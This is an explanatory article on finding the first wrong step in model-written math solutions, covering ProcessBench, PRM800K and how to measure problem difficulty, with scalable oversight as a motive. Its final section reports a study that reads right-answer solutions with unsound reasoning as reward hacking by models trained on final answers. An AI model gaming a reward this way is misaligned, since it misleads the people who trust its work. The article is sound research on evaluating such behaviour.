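# Finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution as problems get harder

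## What it means to find the first wrong step

Language models solve mathematics problems by writing out a solution step by step. Many of these solutions contain a mistake, and an early mistake can invalidate everything that follows. Step-level verification is the task of finding where, if anywhere, a solution goes wrong. The checker may be a person or another model. Researchers use the task to test how well models can check mathematical work. They also use models trained for it to pick the best of several solutions or to give feedback to a model in training.

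In its usual form, the task is to find the earliest step that contains a mistake. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the checker a problem P and a solution divided into steps s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, and the checker must output an index i. If every step is correct, i is −1. Otherwise, i is the number of the step where the earliest error occurs. The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions for which human experts agreed on the value of i. Each step is a paragraph and counting starts at zero, so "step 2" is the third paragraph of a solution. The index also depends on where the paragraph breaks fall. Joining the first two paragraphs would move an error from step 2 to step 1 without changing the mathematics.

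### A worked example

One ProcessBench item asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote a five-step solution and got 28. The correct answer is 152.

| Step | What the solution claims | The claim taken alone | The solution up to this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360° | True | No error |
| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208° | True | No error |
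| 2 | cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | False | Contains an error |
| 3 | Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28° | True | Contains an error |
| 4 | Therefore n = 28 | False, though it follows from the steps before | Contains an error |

The correct output is 2. The identity in step 2 has the wrong sign, since cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The error is easy to miss because the sentence that introduces the identity is partly right. The graph of cosine is symmetric about 180°, but the formula for that symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ). This formula gives cos 208° = cos 152°, and 152 is in the required range.

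A checker who knew that the answer should be 152 could reject this solution at once, but the task also requires identifying the first wrong step. An output of 4, given because step 4 states a wrong answer, fails just as −1 does, since the first error comes earlier.

Step 3 shows why the task stops at the first error. An annotator judging the step alone would mark it correct, because cos(−28°) does equal cos 28°, but one considering its place in the argument might well mark it wrong, because it moves the solution closer to 28. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a solution that finds x = 2 instead of x = 3, then uses that value in algebra with no further mistakes. People can reasonably disagree about whether that algebra is correct, so the benchmark does not require judging it.

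Researchers who do need labels for the later steps follow different conventions. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of olympiad-level solutions, count any step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong, as a strict competition marker would. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) also fails steps that build on a mistake, but passes a later step that corrects it or starts a new and sound approach. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the choice by discarding everything after the first incorrect step. Even the strict rule is open to dispute in the cosine example, because cosine is even regardless of step 2, and only the solution's use of that fact derives from step 2. None of these conventions changes the verdict on step 2, which is the best practical reason for asking only about the first error.

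Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, formally define correctness for prefixes of a solution, where a prefix is everything from the problem statement up to a given step. A prefix is labeled 0 if it contains no error and 1 if it contains one. Adding steps cannot remove an earlier error, so the labels can change from 0 to 1 but never back. For the cosine solution the labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the first wrong step is where they change to 1. A checker that labels every prefix correctly has therefore found the first error, and the difficult question about step 3 does not arise.

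This definition suits a finished argument better than exploratory reasoning, in which a model may make a mistake and then correct it. Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main treatment, and *Beyond the First Error* includes a rule for corrective steps because a first-error label misses these repairs.

### What counts as an error

Finding the first error presupposes a standard for what an error is. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators four kinds, without treating the list as complete:

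- Mathematical errors: wrong calculations, wrong algebra or wrongly applied formulas.
- Logical errors: invalid deductions, unwarranted assumptions or other flawed reasoning.
- Conceptual errors: a misunderstanding of a mathematical concept or of the problem.
- Completeness errors: a missing condition, constraint or justification without which the solution does not hold.

The annotators did not have to record the type of error they found, because Zheng and colleagues judged that classifying errors this way was intractable. The cosine item supports their judgment. Step 2 misapplies a formula, which makes it a mathematical error, but the cause may well be a misunderstanding of symmetry about 180°, which would make it a conceptual one.

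Completeness errors can be harder to find than other errors because the fault lies in what the solution leaves out, so the checker has to know what the argument needed. A false identity is written on the page, and a checker can test it by substituting a number. Pandit and colleagues describe a case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about an olympiad problem but proved it for only one input. The human annotators caught the gap, but an open model that the researchers tested as a checker passed the step without mentioning it.

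Standards also vary in strictness. Hard2Verify gives no credit to a step that invokes a lemma unless the solution states and applies the lemma properly. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels. Its annotators marked a step as negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and could mark it as neutral if it was valid but misleading or unhelpful. Two careful annotators following different instructions could therefore correctly identify different steps as the first wrong one in the same solution.

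### The models involved

Four kinds of model appear in this research, and they differ in what goes in and what comes out.

A generator writes the solution that someone else will check. In the cosine example, the generator is Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The choice of generator determines which mistakes there are to find.

A critic model is a general language model that researchers prompt to check solutions. It receives the problem and the solution with its paragraphs numbered, and returns a written review that ends in an index. Zheng and colleagues print the review that one such model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote of the cosine solution. The review accepts steps 0 and 1, questions the identity in step 2, and then tests it with θ = 30°. Since cos 30° is √3/2 and cos 150° is −√3/2, the identity fails, and the review ends with the correct index. The review also describes cos θ = cos(360° − θ) as a symmetry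 about 360° and plays down any symmetry about 180°, although the formula expresses symmetry about 180°. This error doesn't affect the model's score, because the benchmark grades only the index.

A process reward model (PRM) receives the same problem and solution but is trained to give each step a correctness score instead of writing a review. Lightman and colleagues obtain all the scores from a single pass of the model over the whole solution. The simplest way to turn the scores into an index is to take the first step that scores below a fixed threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a PRM gives the five cosine steps the scores 0.98, 0.95, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the output is step 2, and the scores of steps 3 and 4 do not affect the result.

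*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) treats the scores as probabilities. The probability that a given step is the first error is then the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the chances that each earlier step is right. For step 2, this is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 0.74. The probability that the solution contains no error is the product of all five scores, about 0.03.

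Gadetsky and colleagues point out that some researchers define a PRM's score as the probability that a step is correct, while others define it as the probability that a solution continued from that step will reach the right answer. The two may be close on easy problems, but they can differ widely on hard ones, because a correct opening step may still leave the generator with little chance of reaching the answer. A score of the second kind would fall as problems got harder even if no step were wrong, so anyone comparing PRMs across levels of difficulty has to know which definition each one uses.

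An outcome reward model takes a problem and a complete solution and returns a single score. Lightman and colleagues train theirs to predict whether a solution is correct, which they usually determine by checking the final answer automatically. A good outcome reward model would give the cosine solution a low score but would not indicate that the first error is in step 2. It can also learn to give high scores to solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, because the automatic check marks them correct. Since an outcome reward model cannot locate the first wrong step, "verifier" here means a critic model or a PRM.

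### Two expectations about difficulty

Does finding the first erroneous step get harder as the problem itself gets harder to solve? There are plausible arguments for opposite answers.

One argument starts from the fact that checking is local. To judge step 2 of the cosine solution, a checker needs the problem, the earlier steps and some trigonometry, but not the answer. Someone who had no idea how to find n could use the test with θ = 30° just as well. The checker examines one concrete attempt and does not have to search among possible approaches, as a solver does. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) builds on this intuition and finds a similar gap within checking, where judging whether a proposed error is real appears to be easier than judging a whole solution. If difficulty lies mostly in discovering an approach, harder problems should be much harder to solve but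 only a little harder to check, perhaps because their solutions are longer.

Computer science offers some support for this view, but less than people sometimes suppose. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that when a question has exactly one correct answer, producing it is computationally harder than verifying it, assuming P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find). When many answers are correct, verifying can be harder, because a solver needs only one of them while a verifier must be able to tell correct answers from similar incorrect ones. Proofs are much closer to this second situation, since a theorem may have many valid proofs and a flawed proof may differ from a valid one by a single missing case. The formal result also concerns checking an answer, not locating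 a mistake.

The opposing argument is that checkers who could not have solved the problem will not recognise a bad step. They may lack the concept that the step misuses, or may not see that a claim that looks routine is the crux of the problem and needs a proof. The annotators of ProcessBench, who had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, reported a similar difficulty. They only had to find errors in solutions already written, but when they were unsure how to solve a problem, they became hesitant, worked more slowly and produced worse labels. Zheng and colleagues then gave them reference solutions to help.

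In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues ranked critic models by how well they judged individual steps. The order roughly matched the models' ability to solve very hard problems, and the weakest critics marked nearly every step as correct. The researchers suggest that a model may need some baseline ability to solve problems before it can verify solutions. A ranking across models cannot establish this, because stronger models tend to be better at most things.

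In a separate analysis, they had three models check their own solutions and compared the share of steps each model wrote correctly with the share it then judged correctly. The second share was consistently higher, which they take as a sign that verifying tends to be easier than solving. This is a low bar, though, because a checker that approved every step without reading it would agree with the human annotators on exactly the correct steps, making its two shares equal. Scoring above that level shows that the models detect some errors, but not that they can find the first error in a problem they cannot solve.

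The two arguments may hold for different kinds of errors. A sign error in a long olympiad solution can be as easy to test as the one in the cosine example, while a missing case may be impossible to notice without already knowing the outline of a full proof. If so, the effect of difficulty would depend on which errors become more common as problems get harder.

It is also unclear whether the performance of PRMs declines at the same rate as solving does. A critic model can work on the problem before it gives a verdict, as a human marker might. A PRM of the kind that Lightman and colleagues trained produces its scores in one pass, without writing any working. This should be little handicap if checking is local, but if checking depends on being able to solve the problem, a PRM has to rely on whatever ability it gained in training.

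Whether checking stays easier than solving affects how well people can supervise AI systems that solve problems their supervisors cannot. Researchers call this aim scalable oversight, and Zheng and colleagues give it as a motive for ProcessBench. If checking does stay easier, a person or a modest model could oversee a much stronger solver, but otherwise checkers will fail on the problems where nobody else can tell whether the solution is right. Checking the final answer avoids this problem only where someone already knows the answer or can easily test it, and Lightman and colleagues expect this to stop being true in more complex domains. They observe that without such an answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake.

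## Measuring how hard a problem is

Testing either argument requires a way to rank problems by difficulty, and researchers use several. Some rely on labels that people give to a problem or to the collection it comes from, while others count how often solvers reach the right answer. These rankings disagree, so the same verifier's performance could fall steeply as problems get harder under one ranking and hardly at all under another.

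### Source datasets and assigned levels

The simplest measure of difficulty is the dataset a problem comes from. ProcessBench draws on four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (high-school competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (which both reach olympiad level). Zheng and colleagues report results for each dataset and treat them as increasingly difficult in that order.

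Using the source dataset as the measure of difficulty takes no extra work, and GSM8K is plainly easier than Omni-MATH, but the label describes a whole collection rather than each problem in it. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) object in *Easy2Hard-Bench* that several competition-style benchmarks, including OlympiadBench, add other material, such as university entrance questions, and so do not cover the range of difficulty evenly. The solutions also differ between datasets. In ProcessBench, flawed solutions average 5.3 steps on GSM8K and 8.9 on OlympiadBench, and Zheng and colleagues dropped the weaker generators from the two olympiad-level sets. Moving from one dataset to another therefore changes the length of the solutions and the models that wrote them, as well as the problems.

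Difficulty levels assigned to individual problems are finer. MATH has five levels, and *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) has a scale from 0 to 10 with steps as small as a quarter of a point. Gao, Song and colleagues took their ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. For competitions the site did not rate, they asked GPT-4o to assign a rating based on examples, so not all of the ratings are human judgments.

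Assigned levels do track how models perform, but unevenly. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that with enough samples, models eventually solved nearly all Level 1 problems in MATH, while many at Level 5 stayed unsolved. Gao and colleagues grouped their scale into four bands, and three of their fifteen models show how differently the bands can behave:

| Share of problems solved | Levels 1–3 | Levels 3–5 | Levels 5–7 | Levels 7–10 |
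|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 53.1% | 10.9% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 68.4% | 25.0% | 21.8% | 15.8% |
| o1-mini | 82.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% | 42.7% |

For GPT-4o, almost all of the drop is between the first band and the second. The three weakest models, including Mathstral, did better in the third band than in the second. If a verifier's performance declined evenly from band to band, it would match the human scale rather than how hard the problems were for these solvers.

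### Solve rates

A problem's solve rate, the share of a model's sampled solutions that reach the right answer, directly measures how hard the problem is for that model. Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each test problem from one generator and divided the problems into quintiles by solve rate. They used the quintiles to compare how well their reward models chose among solutions. Solve rate suits that comparison because it measures difficulty for the same generator whose solutions the reward models evaluate.

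Grouping problems by how often one model solves them measures only how hard they are for that model, whatever the groups are called. *GanitLLM* (2026), a project on mathematical reasoning in Bengali, sorts problems by how often Qwen3-32B solves them in 32 attempts. It labels problems with one to eight successes "Olympiad". Under this rule, 2.5% of a Bengali test set of grade-school problems gets that label.

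Averaging over many solvers reduces the dependence on one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, sampled 64 solutions per problem from each of 15 models, 14 of them open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and the other GPT-4o. If p̂_G(x) is the share of generator G's 64 attempts at problem x that reach the right answer, and 𝒢 is the pool of generators, then

d(x) = (1/|𝒢|) · Σ p̂_G(x), summed over every G in 𝒢.

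Although they call d(x) difficulty, a high value means an easy problem. They split the problems into four equal groups by this score, from "hardest" to "easiest".

The average doesn't show how successes are distributed across models. Suppose that five models always solve a problem, five solve it half the time and five never do. Its d(x) is 0.5, the same as for a problem that all fifteen solve half the time. A verifier built on one of the five strongest models would always be able to solve the first problem, but would solve the second only half the time.

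Where that distinction matters, the verifier's own solve rate is the right measure. Zhou and colleagues obtain it by prompting each verifier to solve the problems itself, again 64 times, and averaging the results over all problems or over a band of d(x). Keeping a separate rate for each problem would allow a direct test of the claim that verifiers miss errors in problems they could not have solved.

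This measure works for critic models but not for PRMs, which don't write solutions. The nearest substitute is the solve rate of the model the PRM was trained from. Zheng and colleagues, for example, made a PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct by replacing the part that produces text with one that classifies steps. The original model's solve rate indicates its ability before PRM training, but the training may have raised or lowered that ability.

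All these rates require an answer key. Without one, Zhou and colleagues estimate difficulty from how much a model's answers vary. They sample eight answers from a small model, compute the entropy of the answers (a measure of how spread out they are) and divide by the largest possible value. Eight identical answers score 0 and eight different ones score 1. If four answers agree, two others agree and the last two are unique, the score is 0.58. The trends they had found with d(x) also held with this estimate. However, eight identical wrong answers also score 0, so the estimate rates a problem as easy when the model makes the same mistake every time.

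Even with an answer key, a solve rate measures only how often the final answer is right, and a solution can contain an error and still reach the right answer. Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, annotators found an error in 3.5% of those for GSM8K and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH. Solve rates therefore overstate how often models solve problems with correct reasoning, most of all on the hardest problems.

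### Contest results and a common scale

Human solve rates exist for some problems too. Ding and colleagues collected them from three American competitions, the AMC, AIME and HMMT, which publish the percentage of entrants who solved each problem. These figures come from many real attempts and don't depend on language models, but the entrants' ability differs between competitions. Students qualify for the AIME by doing well on the AMC, so a problem that 30% of AIME entrants solve is harder than one that 30% of AMC entrants solve. Ding and colleagues left out proof questions because they needed answers with a single short form.

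Item response theory, a method from educational testing, accounts for uneven groups of solvers by estimating solvers' ability and problems' difficulty together. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) sets out the simplest version, in which a solver of ability θ succeeds on a problem of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)). The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 12% when it is two units lower. Fitting the model means finding the values of θ and b that best explain who solved what, so a weak solver's success is stronger evidence that a problem is easy than a strong solver's. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (2024) uses related statistical models to compare language models with people in eighth-grade mathematics. One of them handles partial credit, which would be needed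 for marking proofs.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted the simple version to published results from 5,870 language models on GSM8K and 4,437 on MATH. They fitted each dataset separately, so a difficulty of 1 on GSM8K does not equal a difficulty of 1 on MATH. If every model attempts every problem, the simple version ranks problems in the same order as the share of models that solve them. It improves on that ranking when different solvers attempt different problems.

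More elaborate versions add a discrimination parameter for how sharply a problem separates strong solvers from weak ones. These versions can fail when discrimination is close to zero, because the difficulty estimate is then a ratio with a tiny denominator. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this instability and finds the lowest average discrimination in three mathematics subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. With such low discrimination, a single badly estimated problem can dominate a subject's average difficulty.

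### Different reasons for being hard

The measures disagree partly because they reflect different causes of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues compared their model-based rankings with features that people associate with hard problems, using a rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. A plausible reason is that GSM8K's grade-school problems use only elementary operations, so requiring more steps is one of the few ways to make them harder, whereas a competition problem in MATH can have a short solution that is hard to find.

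One such problem in PRM800K asks for a simplification of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator's solve rate was 0.1%, which out of 1,860 attempts means one or two successes. A successful solution that Lightman and colleagues print runs as follows, with the explanations removed:

1. tan 100° + 4 sin 100° = (sin 100° + 4 sin 100° cos 100°) / cos 100°
2. = (sin 100° + 2 sin 200°) / cos 100°
3. = (sin 100° − 2 sin 20°) / cos 100°
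4. = (cos 10° − 2 sin 20°) / (−sin 10°)
5. = (2 sin 20° − cos 10°) / sin 10°
6. = (cos 10° − √3 sin 10° − cos 10°) / sin 10°
7. = −√3

Each line follows from the one before by a textbook identity or simple algebra. The hard part is choosing which identities to use, especially writing 20° as 30° − 10° to reach line 6. A checker does not have to make that choice and can confirm with a calculator that every line equals about −1.732. If the solution had replaced sin 200° with sin 20° in line 3, the value would have jumped to about −9.61, exposing the error at that step. The PRM ranked this correct solution above all the other attempts.

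Another PRM800K problem has a higher solve rate, 18.5%, yet the same PRM missed the error in a solution to it. Alice and Bob each have five balls, one of each colour. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts 30 possible exchanges and five that work, one for each colour, which gives 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour he received and can return either, so ten exchanges work and the answer is 1/3. The wrong sentence sounds reasonable, and finding the fault takes the same insight as solving the problem. The two examples cannot show how often solve rates mislead, because Lightman and colleagues chose them as illustrations and because accepting a right solution is a different task from catching a wrong one. They do show that the difficulty of checking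 a solution can differ, in either direction, from what the solve rate suggests.

A problem can also be hard because its solution is long. If a solver gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, a five-step solution has no wrong steps 77% of the time, and a twenty-step solution only 36%. A checker has more steps to read in the longer solution, but the individual steps aren't necessarily harder to judge.

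Unfamiliar material may be as hard for the checker as for the solver. In Gao and colleagues' tests, o1-mini solved 67.8% of algebra problems but only 37.7% of discrete mathematics problems, and they suspect that training data for discrete mathematics is scarce. A verifier trained on similar data would probably have the same gap. Neither a solve rate nor a level from 1 to 10 shows whether a problem is hard because the material is unfamiliar, because it needs a trick, or because the calculation is long.

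### Sampling error in low solve rates

Solve rates are estimates, and their relative uncertainty is greatest for the hardest problems. One success in 64 attempts gives a rate of 1.6%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to 8.4%, a factor of about 200. With 32 successes, the interval is wider in percentage points, from 37% to 63%, but its ends differ by a factor of less than two.

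With only 64 attempts, a problem like the one about tan 100° would show no successes 94% of the time, and a problem with a true success rate of 2% would show none more than a quarter of the time. A ranking from 64 samples can therefore separate hard problems from easy ones, but the order within the hardest group is largely chance. d(x) pools 960 attempts per problem, so its sampling standard error is at most about 1.6 percentage points. That figure doesn't account for the choice of models, and a different pool would give different values however many samples each model supplied.

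A solve rate of zero is especially hard to interpret. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) drew six samples per problem from each of four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 28.7% to 43.5% of MATH problems were never solved. The researchers then made six more attempts, one that always took the most likely next word and five that also altered the model's internal state. These solved 10.3% to 22.9% of the previously unsolved problems across GSM8K and MATH. The researchers acknowledge that the altered runs do not show what the model would do in ordinary use. Six samples are also very few, since a model with a true solve rate of 20% on a problem would fail all six about a quarter of the time.

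Many of the recovered problems allowed two coherent readings, and all six samples followed the wrong one. A score of zero can also come from a mistake in the answer key, which is one reason *GanitLLM* discards problems that its model never solves. In a study of checking, that rule would discard the most interesting problems along with the faulty ones, so it is better to have someone inspect the problems that score zero.

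### How rankings age

A ranking of problems by solve rate depends on which models were tested and when. As models improve, solve rates approach 100% and the differences between problems shrink. In *Omni-MATH*, GPT-4o solved problems in the easiest band 4.3 times as often as those in the hardest. For o1-mini, also released in 2024, the ratio was 1.9.

The order of difficulty can also change. *RealMath* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, takes its difficulty labels from four older models. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75% on problems labelled "Medium" and 71.4% on those labelled "Easy". *RealMath* attributes this to the numbers of problems in the two groups, and a gap that small could well be chance. There is also evidence that rankings last. When Kordi and colleagues tested Qwen3 models that had not been used to make their ranking, accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of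 problems to the hardest. Broad difficulty groups seem to carry over to newer models better than fine distinctions do.

A difficulty ranking based on model solve rates can also become obsolete when problems and their solutions enter the training data. A high solve rate may then reflect memory, making a problem look easy even though the reasoning is as hard as before. Human contest results stay fixed, so they are a useful reference when model rankings shift.

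### Choosing a measure

No measure suits every study, and the choice should follow from the comparison that the researcher wants to make.

| Question | Measure to use | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Do published scores fall on harder material? | Source dataset or assigned level | Solution length and generators may change too |
| Does checking get harder as models in general find problems harder? | d(x) from a fixed pool | Depends on the models in the pool |
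| Can a verifier check problems that it cannot solve? | The verifier's own solve rate on each problem | A PRM needs its starting model as a substitute |
| How useful is a verifier for one generator's work? | That generator's solve rate | Does not transfer to other generators |
| Does checking get harder as people find problems harder? | Contest results, adjusted for the entrants | Few proof problems |

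Testing whether PRMs decline at the same rate as solving is more demanding, because it requires a measured decline in solving to compare with the decline in checking. Solve rates provide this measurement, but dataset names don't. Using the same attempts to sort problems and to measure solving exaggerates the difference between groups, because problems with unlucky attempts land in the hardest group and those with lucky attempts land in the easiest. Half the attempts should therefore sort the problems, and the other half should measure solving. The verifier can then check solutions from the same groups. A published result should name the models in the pool, their versions and the number of attempts.

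## Building a set of solutions with labelled errors

To measure how well a checker finds the first error, a researcher needs solutions in which someone has already marked it. Building such a set means deciding which problems to use, who or what writes the solutions, where each step begins and ends, what the annotators may see, what counts as a wrong step and how to check the labels. Any of these choices can make checking appear to get harder as problems get harder, for reasons unrelated to the checker.

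The two most important sets of human labels here are PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues built to train a PRM, and ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues built to test checkers. They differ in nearly every design choice.

### Choosing problems and solutions

PRM800K has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, all from MATH. Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 problems from the MATH test set into their training data to reduce overfitting and kept the other 500 for evaluation. ProcessBench also draws on the MATH test set, so a PRM trained on PRM800K may be tested on problems from its training data. Zheng and colleagues removed the overlap before training their own PRM, and anyone who tests a different PRM on ProcessBench should check for it.

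A version of GPT-4 fine-tuned to write one step per line produced every solution in PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues used only one model to get the most from a limited budget for human labels. As a result, the data cannot be used to distinguish mistakes that models make in general from those particular to this one.

They also chose deliberately which solutions to label. About 95% of the labels come from a second phase of ten rounds. In each round, the generator wrote many solutions per problem, the best PRM so far ranked them, and annotators received the highest-ranked solutions with wrong final answers, which Lightman and colleagues call "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. If a PRM gives a high score to a solution with a wrong answer, it has scored at least one step incorrectly, and human labels identify where. The researchers retrained the PRM on the new labels before the next round. In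 a smaller simulation, with a large PRM standing in for the annotators, a similar selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions uniformly.

This is an efficient way to collect training data, but it gives a poor sample for testing. The errors are the ones that a particular series of PRMs missed, and few solutions are sound. Only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions end correctly, compared with 85.1% in the short first phase.

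ProcessBench has 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 for each of its other three tiers. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. All twelve solved GSM8K problems, but a bug removed two of the larger models from MATH, and Zheng and colleagues excluded the weaker models from the olympiad-level tiers, leaving eight.

Within each tier, half the solutions have the right final answer and half have a wrong one. This provides plenty of flawed solutions even on easy problems, but it also means that the share of wrong answers in a tier doesn't measure how often models fail there. Since models get the right answer more often on easier problems, the right-answer half of a tier probably contains easier problems than the wrong-answer half. A checker's acceptance rate and its location accuracy may therefore be measured on somewhat different problems,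 even within one tier.

### Dividing solutions into steps

The PRM800K generator had learned to put each step on its own line, so its solutions needed no further division. Some of the twelve ProcessBench models split their solutions into fragments too short to contain a complete thought, and others put several deductions into one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert new paragraph breaks without changing the words. The model changed the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the researchers discarded any whose final answer had changed.

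Without the new paragraph breaks, a difference between generators could be mistaken for a difference in checking ability, because a checker is more likely to name the right paragraph when there are only a few long ones. Even with the new breaks, GSM8K solutions are shorter, so picking a paragraph at random succeeds more often there than on OlympiadBench. Errors also tend to come early, mostly in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH and in steps 1 to 5 for the olympiad-level tiers, so a checker could beat random guessing by always naming an early step, without reading the solution.

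### What annotators see and how they label

Lightman and colleagues showed PRM800K annotators the correct final answer because it could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but withheld reference solutions so that they would not favour one route to the answer. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators both, although a reference solution could make an unusual but valid approach look wrong. They tried to limit that risk by telling annotators to verify the model's own steps one at a time.

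In the second phase of PRM800K, annotators stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step. One problem, for example, asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first line of the solution restates the goal and the second proposes factoring both numbers, and the annotator marked both as neutral. The annotator marked the third line as negative because it claims that 200,000 = 2⁵ · 10⁴ = 2⁹ · 5⁴. That product is 320,000, and the correct factorisation is 2⁶ · 5⁵. The annotator did not label the remaining thirteen lines, which reach an answer of 320,000 instead of 40,000.

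Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label in two ways. Their main text reserves it for misleading or unhelpful steps, while their appendix uses it for steps that are correct, reasonable and easy to verify but make no progress towards the solution. The first two lines above fit the appendix's description. Anyone who converts PRM800K into first-error labels has to decide whether neutral steps count as correct or wrong. Zheng and colleagues counted them as correct when they trained their PRM. Counting them as wrong would move the first error in this example to the opening line, which contains no mistake.

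ProcessBench avoids the issue by recording a single index for each solution.

### Checking the labels

Before the second phase of PRM800K, each annotator labelled 30 solutions in which Lightman and colleagues had already marked the wrong steps. Only annotators who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. Each later round included 10 to 20 more such solutions, and the researchers removed annotators whose work got worse.

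These tests screen annotators but don't check their individual labels, and an annotator could pass despite disagreeing with the researchers on a quarter of the questions. Some wrong labels among 800,000 are acceptable for training a PRM, because the errors partly average out. But when the labels are used to evaluate a checker, each wrong label causes a correct judgement to be scored as an error.

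For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues required three experts to agree on the same index, adding up to two more experts when the first three differed, and discarded solutions that never reached agreement. They also discarded solutions whose final answer didn't match the reference answer but in which the experts had found no error. These made up fewer than 1% of cases and came mostly from the olympiad-level tiers. Either the experts had missed an error or the reference answer was wrong. This check can't catch an error that the experts miss in a solution with the right final answer, so such a solution enters the benchmark labelled as correct.

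Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ProcessBench may contain wrong labels, particularly for olympiad-level problems. Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect checker can get, which can distort comparisons between tiers. If, hypothetically, 2% of labels were wrong on GSM8K and 10% on Omni-MATH, a perfect checker would agree with 98% of the labels on GSM8K and 90% on Omni-MATH, so it would appear to be eight points worse on the harder problems. New experts could estimate the real limits by relabelling a random sample from each tier. The solutions most worth rereading are those where several strong checkers agree with one another but disagree with the label.

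Little of PRM800K is usable as a test set. Zheng and colleagues count only 90 complete solutions, all from the test portion of the first phase. Second-phase solutions end at the first error, so a checker could locate every error by naming the last step. The count could be higher, because the released files also contain the full text of the second-phase solutions, and a researcher could restore the missing steps. But this would not add other generators or more error-free solutions, and the errors would still be ones that earlier PRMs missed.

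### Right answers reached by faulty reasoning

In ProcessBench, the share of solutions that reach the right answer but contain an error rises with each tier. The last column of the table shows how a perfect checker would fare if a study treated every solution with a right answer as correct.

| Tier | Right-answer solutions | Solutions with an error | Share with an error | Apparent acceptance rate of a perfect checker |
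|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% | 81.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% | 48.2% |

If a study judged solutions only by their final answers, a perfect checker would appear to get much worse as problems got harder. Each time the checker caught a real error in a solution with the right answer, the study would record a false alarm, and these false alarms would become more common with difficulty. A checker that ignored the reasoning and only compared answers would get a perfect score.

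Using different generators for different tiers is unlikely to explain the rise, since Zheng and colleagues found the rise for every model and no model had a notably higher rate than the rest. One plausible cause is that a competition problem may ask for a number that a solver can guess from small cases, while a sound solution has to prove that the pattern holds. Grade-school problems have fewer such shortcuts.

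Careful labels remove the false alarms, but some flawed solutions still reach the right answer. In ProcessBench, these make up 3.4% of the flawed solutions for GSM8K and 34.1% of those for Omni-MATH. A critic model that solved every problem correctly and rejected any solution with a different answer would therefore catch 96.6% of the flawed solutions for GSM8K but only 65.9% of those for Omni-MATH. To catch the rest, it would have to find the error in the reasoning. Part of any decline in performance across ProcessBench may therefore occur because comparing answers catches fewer flawed solutions, even for critic models that can solve all the problems.

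Stronger generators had the same weakness. For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students assessed solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models trained with rewards for correct final answers. Of 117 solutions with the right answer, 49.6% had sound reasoning. The share was 53.8% for problems from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad and 57.7% for high-school olympiad problems from an online forum. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning, although with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 25%. The annotators counted solutions that guessed a result from examples as unsound, a strict but reasonable standard for olympiad work. Guo and colleagues interpret the results as reward hacking, meaning that training on final answers taught the models to take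 shortcuts. The study did not test this explanation by comparing the models with versions trained another way.

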